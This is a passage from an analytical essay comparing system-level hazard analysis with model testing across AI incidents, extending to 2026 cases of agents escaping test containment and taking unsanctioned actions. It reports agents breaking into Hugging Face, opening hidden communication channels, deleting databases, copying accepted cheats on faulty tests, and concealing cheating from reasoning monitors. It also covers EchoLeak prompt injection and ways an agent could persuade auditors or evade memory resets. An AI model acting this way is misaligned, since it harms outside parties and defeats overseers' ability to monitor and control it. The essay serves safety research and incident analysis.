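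This difference probably comes from what each analysis included. The STPA diagram included the two teams, while the FMEA list contained only data-processing steps, though an analyst could have added "deliver the requirements" as another step. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. The study compared two safety-engineering methods and did not test a model.

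Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They developed it on three systems: a Dutch model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian algorithm that sets insulin doses without a person in the loop, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They kept most of STPA but made some changes. In PHASE, the same AI system can be an adviser in one hospital and a controller in another, depending on whether doctors must follow its warnings. Analysts using PHASE also look for harm that arises when an update changes a model's abilities but the safeguards stay the same, as happened with Tessa.

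One hazard of the sepsis model was that a doctor would trust or misread a warning and make the wrong diagnosis. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon write that an audit of the model's accuracy or fairness would not reveal this, because a doctor could still misunderstand a model that passed. The argument is convincing but untested, since they did not carry out such an audit for comparison. They also acknowledge that the results of a system analysis depend on the analyst, and suggest having several people analyse the same system and check each other's lists.

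*Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, makes the boldest claim for STPA. It reports that the method's first steps revealed a mismatch between the purpose of opioid risk scores and what they predict, which earlier researchers had needed substantial work to identify. American doctors and pharmacists consult these scores before supplying opioids. The programmes behind the scores aim to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the scores predict whether drugs will be diverted to illegal use. Patients who are refused a prescription may turn to something more dangerous, so a score could predict diversion accurately and still contribute to deaths.

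But the mismatch was already known, and the team had read recent research on these scores, which would have made the problem easier to find quickly. The study also took some of its most striking facts from model-centred work. An earlier evaluation of similar models had found that only 11 percent of the patients with the highest 1 percent of scores were correctly flagged, and that this group included 37 percent of the patients who needed help. STPA can prompt an analyst to ask about false alarms, but the analyst still needs a test to find out how many there are.

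Their other case, police face recognition, shows how the two kinds of information work together. If a system is 99.9 percent accurate and the police use it on each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults, it will misidentify

5,400,000 × 0.001 = 5,400 people.

Working out how many people were at risk of wrongful suspicion requires both the error rate, from testing the model, and the number of searches, from studying its use.

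Jatho and colleagues also suggest that STPA could have revealed, early in the healthcare risk score's development, the need to check it for racial disparities. It might have, but they did not test this with analysts who had never heard of the case.

None of the three studies directly compared its method with model-centred analysis of the same system. The work also comes from a small, overlapping group of people. Dobbe helped to write the PHASE guideline, and Joshua Kroll and Andrew Smart, who both helped to write the critique *Unsafe at any AUC*, each co-wrote one of the other two studies. This overlap does not make their results wrong, but a comparison by people with no stake in the answer would be more persuasive.

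### Where the causes were visible

The cases give a rough answer. In the table below, "tests of the model" includes tests of the software that interprets its inputs or acts on its outputs. "Use" means the people, equipment and other software around the model, which an analyst can often examine before a failure. "Organisation" means decisions and communication within or between the responsible bodies.

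| Visible in | Case | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model | Uber | Software discarded an object's history when it reclassified the object |
| Tests of the model | Cruise | Software misjudged where the car had hit the woman |
| Tests of the model | Epic's sepsis model | Version 1 ranked patients poorly before doctors suspected sepsis |
| Tests of the model | Healthcare risk score | Model predicted cost instead of illness |
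| Tests of the model | Tessa | Chatbot generated dieting advice |
| Tests of the model | GPT-4o | Training rewarded flattery |
| Use only | Waymo | Many cars asked for help at once |
| Use only | Epic's sepsis model | Alerts rose sharply as the mix of patients changed |
| Use only | Sepsis Watch | Some physicians resisted calls from nurses |
| Use only | Replit | Testing and live use shared a database |
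| Use only | PocketOS | A token the agent found allowed it to delete data and backups together |
| Organisation only | Uber | Supervisors seldom watched recordings of drivers working alone |
| Organisation only | Cruise | What remote staff saw did not reach the people briefing regulators |
| Organisation only | Healthcare risk score | Nobody routinely compared scores with illness |
| Organisation only | Tessa | NEDA did not know that the chatbot could write its own answers |
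| Organisation only | GPT-4o | OpenAI released the update despite testers' unease |

The sorting is a matter of judgement, and the number of rows in each group means little because an analyst could split one cause into three. The sorting also leaves out causes that nobody has established, such as why Air Canada's chatbot gave the wrong answer or why the coding agents deleted anything.

Testing the model could have exposed at least one important cause of most of the failures. But choosing the right test often required knowing how people would use the system, as with the healthcare score and Tessa.

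Better tests would not have found the causes in the organisation. No experiment on Uber's software could have revealed that supervisors were not watching the recordings.

System analysts can miss causes too. Stanton and colleagues missed the discarded tracking history in all eight of their analyses of the Uber crash. They lacked the technical evidence, and including more levels of government in a chart could not replace it.

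### Why "would have missed" is hard to prove

The claim that model-centred analysis would have missed a cause is untested in most of these cases, because nobody gave a separate team the model alone and recorded what it found. The investigators who found the causes already knew that harm had occurred, and usually knew where to look. A model-centred team given the same information might have found them too. For example, a team told that a chatbot had harmed people with eating disorders would surely ask it about dieting.

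A developer's failure to find a fault does not show that its methods could not have found it. OpenAI could have tested its GPT-4o update for sycophancy before releasing it, but did not. Similarly, an STPA enthusiast's claim that the method could have caught a known failure does not show that it would have, because the analyst already knew what the failure was.

### An experiment that could test the claim

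A fair test would have to start before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could build realistic copies of AI products, including software, staff instructions, contracts and people playing the users, and plant faults in each copy. Some faults would be in the model, such as a bad label, and others in its surroundings, such as an alert that nobody receives or an update that the customer isn't told about.

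The researchers would then randomly assign teams to three groups. The first could test the model as much as it liked but would see nothing else. The second would carry out STPA using documents and interviews, without running the model. The third would divide the same number of hours between the two methods. Each team would submit a ranked list of perhaps ten predicted causes of harm, since a team that could list hundreds would find many faults by luck. Judges who did not know which method a team had used would compare the lists with the planted faults.

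The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose one method finds 60 percent of the faults and another finds 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each method would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94 faults.

With five faults in each product, that means 19 analyses per method. The number would be higher in practice, because a team's skill tends to affect its results on several faults in the same product. The lead analyst of the image-generator study spent 10 to 12 hours on each of its limited analyses. At that rate, 57 analyses for the three groups would take roughly 570 to 680 hours. A research programme could afford that, though building the products would cost much more.

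The choice of faults could decide the result, because planting mostly broken communication would favor STPA and planting mostly bad labels would favor model testing. The researchers could copy the mix found in real incidents, but the available records come largely from the news. It would be safer to report the results separately for each kind of fault, and to have advocates of both approaches agree on the list of faults before the teams begin.

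## Do the lessons carry over to capable AI agents?

Unlike a sepsis score, which only produces a number, a capable AI agent can work on a task for days, try one approach after another and exchange information with other agents. Two incidents in July 2026 started a dispute about whether system analysis can explain what such agents do. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

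The writer Venkatesh Rao describes two extreme readings of the Hugging Face incident, one as an early outbreak of autonomous machine civilisation and the other as an ordinary security failure. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer whose view is close to the second, says in an interview posted by her employer, the AI Now Institute, that OpenAI neglected basic engineering and that talk of the models' intent lets the company escape responsibility. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, argues that the agents did not need malicious intentions because the system for scoring and detecting their actions was inadequate, according to the university.

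### The same kinds of organisational failure

An agent works with the permissions, instructions and supervision that an organisation gives it, and these can fail in familiar ways. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. Information had stalled in a similar way at Cruise. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in the tests that led to the break-in.

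OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate has the same weakness as Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash data.

Comparing models in different settings is more informative. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. A researcher would have greatly overestimated the danger to customers by studying the model without them, and missed the danger inside the company by studying it only with them.

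The choice of tasks mattered too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so much of the trouble seems to have come from agents stuck on very hard or impossible problems.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) also describes organisational causes. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when it tested earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no real-time monitoring designed for this test.

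Monitoring the tests, or acting on the warning from May, might well have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Khlaaf goes further and says basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented" it. That seems too strong, since the agents got past the containment partly through flaws nobody had known about.

### An STPA of an agent inside an AI company

Before these incidents, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) had tried the method on an agent that writes code and runs experiments at an AI company and has access to the company's secret research. The scenario comes from a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch is part of AI control, research on safeguards that would work even if an agent were trying to get around them.

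The system in the study includes the developer who uses the agent, a weaker but trusted AI model that checks the agent's work, a human auditor, the software that passes requests between them, and a team that can shut everything down. Mylius mapped how these parts control and inform each other, then asked how each control action could become unsafe.

The analysis starts from a list of 18 hazards. The paper shows four of them and pursues one, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. It then works through four examples of how this could come about:

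| Unsafe event | Possible reasons |
|---|---|
| Staff are slow to shut the agent down after an attempted leak | Pressure to finish research; security staff lack the authority to insist |
| The agent retains information after a memory reset | A software bug; nothing checks that the reset worked |
| The human auditor approves malicious work | The agent's messages can persuade the auditor; nobody checks the decision |
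| The agent uses stored files to get around memory resets | Designers assumed that it would use files only for its tasks |

AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of finding hazards, but Mylius found no systematic method described in any detail. Mylius concludes that the safety-case sketch would be stronger if it addressed the factors identified with STPA. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same factors.

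The first two examples in the table need no assumption about what the agent is trying to do, but the last two concern an agent that works against the company. That possibility came from the analyst's choice of which threat to study, not from STPA itself. The method can therefore cover an agent that looks for ways around its safeguards, but only if the analyst thinks to include one.

Another published hazard is that an agent creates unauthorised communication channels. OpenAI's agents did this less than a year later. The match is only partial, because the paper's example is a hidden connection to an outside service, whereas OpenAI's agents also communicated with each other.

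The study demonstrates STPA on paper and does not analyze any real company's system. Mylius recommends that one or two people at an AI company carry out a trial STPA and compare the result with the hazards the company has already found. That comparison would give better evidence of what the method adds.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Many companies now have agents work in teams, and a team can behave very differently from its individual members. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code specifically to pass that test.

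In some experiments, the agents shared a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests, even if it passed by cheating.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted but later reversed by an audit | 68% |
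| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, but they can be combined in a rough calculation of what a single-agent test would miss. Suppose that 16 agents start work with no record to read, and that each has a 7 percent chance of cheating, independently of the others. The chance that at least one cheats is

1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.69.

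If the faulty test then accepts the cheat and every agent reads the record, 94 percent will cheat in the next round. If nobody has cheated, 4 percent will. The expected share in the second round is therefore

0.69 × 0.94 + 0.31 × 0.04 ≈ 0.66.

An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would report a 7 percent cheating rate, but the team's rate would reach about 66 percent by the second round.

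But an evaluator does not always need a whole team to find the problem. In the experiments with real teams, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. An evaluator could also show a single agent a record containing an accepted cheat. As with the healthcare risk score, the tester has to know how people will use the model to choose the right test.

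The spread of cheating also had limits. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and no submission was marked as accepted. On the first problem, after a planted agent cheated, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12 percent, but in teams where a cheat was already recorded as accepted, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

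Most of the spread of cheating can be explained without considering the agents' goals. A faulty check accepted bad work, other software recorded the acceptance, and agents that read the record copied the behaviour. The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results do not show how often cheating starts to spread in ordinary use.

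### Agents can respond to being tested

The main objection to applying these lessons to capable agents is that the earlier systems did not respond to being watched. Epic's sepsis model calculates the same score whether or not a researcher is checking it. A capable agent can use information about its task, graders and tests to change its behavior.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly motivated by a wish to learn how their test was scored. According to OpenAI, most agents already had an answer that would have passed. Many continued because they wrongly expected the scorer to reject it. An analyst who looked only at permissions and monitoring could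 explain how the agents got in, but not why they continued after finding a passing answer.

In October 2026 AISI published a follow-up on why the agent behind the most serious behaviour in its own test behaved that way. The August figures were already a reason to study Claude Mythos 5, which accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions but only 43 of the 122 test runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, with 35 runs, accounted for the other two. These counts overstate the difference between the models, because most of the 17 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

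Repairs are also less dependable when an agent searches for a way around them. One line of code permanently fixed the Mars lander's touchdown fault. By contrast, OpenAI's security repairs in early July happened to remove an unapproved channel between its agents, but the agents had set up another by 8 July.

The same problem affects estimates of how well a barrier works. If access controls stop 99 percent of harmful attempts and an agent makes one attempt, the chance of harm is 1 percent. If it makes 100 different attempts, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

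1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts to get past a barrier are not independent, so a good barrier may stop all of them for the same reason. But if agents share what they learn, one success can also lead to many. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

Monitoring can make behaviour worse if developers use it in training. Vaid cites earlier research in which the training reward included a monitor's verdict on the agents' reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

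Tests can also fail to predict how models behave in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe tests that models cannot reliably distinguish from real use, but still list models' awareness of being tested as a limitation. After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to build tests that predict real-world behaviour. It also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning seen in one incident and found no single root cause. Analysis that focuses on the model therefore also has difficulty predicting and explaining what these agents do.

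### Adding evidence about the agent's reasoning

A middle position keeps system analysis but adds evidence about how the agent used its information. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are choices made in building the agent, such as its training data and standing instructions. "System" here has a narrower meaning than it does in system analysis. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose well between actions or carry out the chosen one.

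Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information. The software around the model had failed to filter out the instructions, and Copilot had access to both the inbox and the private data. These facts explain how a leak was possible, but not whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of outside text might help in the first case but not in the second.

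Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record an agent's inputs, written reasoning and actions, as well as details of its tools and changes to the system. Investigators of serious incidents might also need access to the model.

This fits STAMP quite well, because a STAMP analyst already asks what model of the process a controller had when it acted. The OpenAI agents' mistaken view of the scorer was a faulty process model, and so was the "landed" value that the Mars lander stored. With an AI agent, however, investigators have to infer the process model partly from what the agent writes.

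An agent's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it, so experiments are better evidence when they are possible. Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. The odds of copying it were about 22 times higher when the record labeled it as accepted than when the record labeled it as rejected, showed that its acceptance had been reversed, or gave it no label. Evidence from inside a model was weaker. In the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, a measure of whether the model represented cheating as permitted averaged 0.49 with the accepted label and 0.35 without labels, but the confidence intervals overlapped considerably.

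The 2026 investigations covered both reasoning and safeguards, but not always in the same inquiry. AISI examined both its own safeguards and what its agent understood, but could not yet tell how far the agent had believed the situation was a fictional test. METR investigated behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, which OpenAI assessed itself. So the independent investigators did not check the part that matters most to Khlaaf's criticism.

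### Real intentions or a useful description

Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) defines anthropomorphism as giving human traits such as intent, emotion and desire to something nonhuman. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to identify the "motives" behind an agent's behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The quotation marks leave open what a motive is here.

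An investigator does not have to settle whether an agent desires anything. Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as a category for analysis, without implying a human-like mental state. Investigators can likewise read the statement that an agent aims at a high score as a prediction. If one route to the score is blocked, the agent will tend to look for another, and if the scoring changes, its behaviour will change too. Experimenters can test both predictions, and engineers can use them to design safeguards.

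Such descriptions can still mislead if they go beyond the evidence. Some of OpenAI's agents found out what the others were doing and declined to join, so ascribing a single motive to "the AI" would misdescribe the group.

Khlaaf and Dooms are right that talking about an agent's intentions can distract people from engineering mistakes. But describing those intentions need not excuse the company that runs the agent. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible without deciding how its chatbot worked. A company that knows its agents look for ways around a barrier has more reason to strengthen the barrier and is more to blame if it doesn't.

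### Which earlier causes carry over

The lesson about permissions carries over unchanged, because an agent can damage only what it can reach, whatever it is trying to do. The database deletions showed this. AI companies have the problem too. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says that a tester METR placed inside Anthropic found overly broad permissions and computing jobs that ran outside the company's monitoring. Persistent agents do make it harder to judge whether a restriction is strong enough.

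The lesson about updates carries over in altered form. Tessa's safeguards did not keep up with an upgrade, and neither did AISI's when it kept accepting a risk it had judged with weaker models in mind. With agents, behaviour can also change between updates. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had begun with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor, thinks people should reassess an agent whenever it gains new capabilities during a long task. Notice of each new version would have helped NEDA, but it is not enough for reassessing an agent during a task.

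The lesson about monitoring also carries over, with one change. The old problem is that organisations don't use the monitoring they have. Uber had cameras but seldom watched the recordings, and OpenAI had monitors but did not run them on these tests. The new problem is that an AI agent may learn to produce reassuring records, especially if developers train it against the monitor. A safety driver could also hide a phone from a camera, so experience with people may be a better guide here than experience with risk scores.

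Proxy labels become more dangerous with capable agents. Optum's model predicted cost as a proxy for illness, which distorted the decisions based on its scores, but the model did not search for ways to exploit the difference between the two. When developers train an agent by reward, the grader is the proxy, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high grade. A bad grader may therefore teach the agent a habit that it carries into other tasks. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the security test.

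Alert burden is largely untested for agents, although the arithmetic is the same as for sepsis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent run in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of these runs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. In a million runs it would raise 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only

90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8%

would be correct. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible rule if false alarms are rare. If they are common, it will repeatedly interrupt useful work, and staff may become quicker to dismiss alerts, as they did with Duke's old sepsis pop-up.

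AI systems can read some of the records, but people then have to decide how far to trust the systems' analysis. Wijk and colleagues had so many long records to examine that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.
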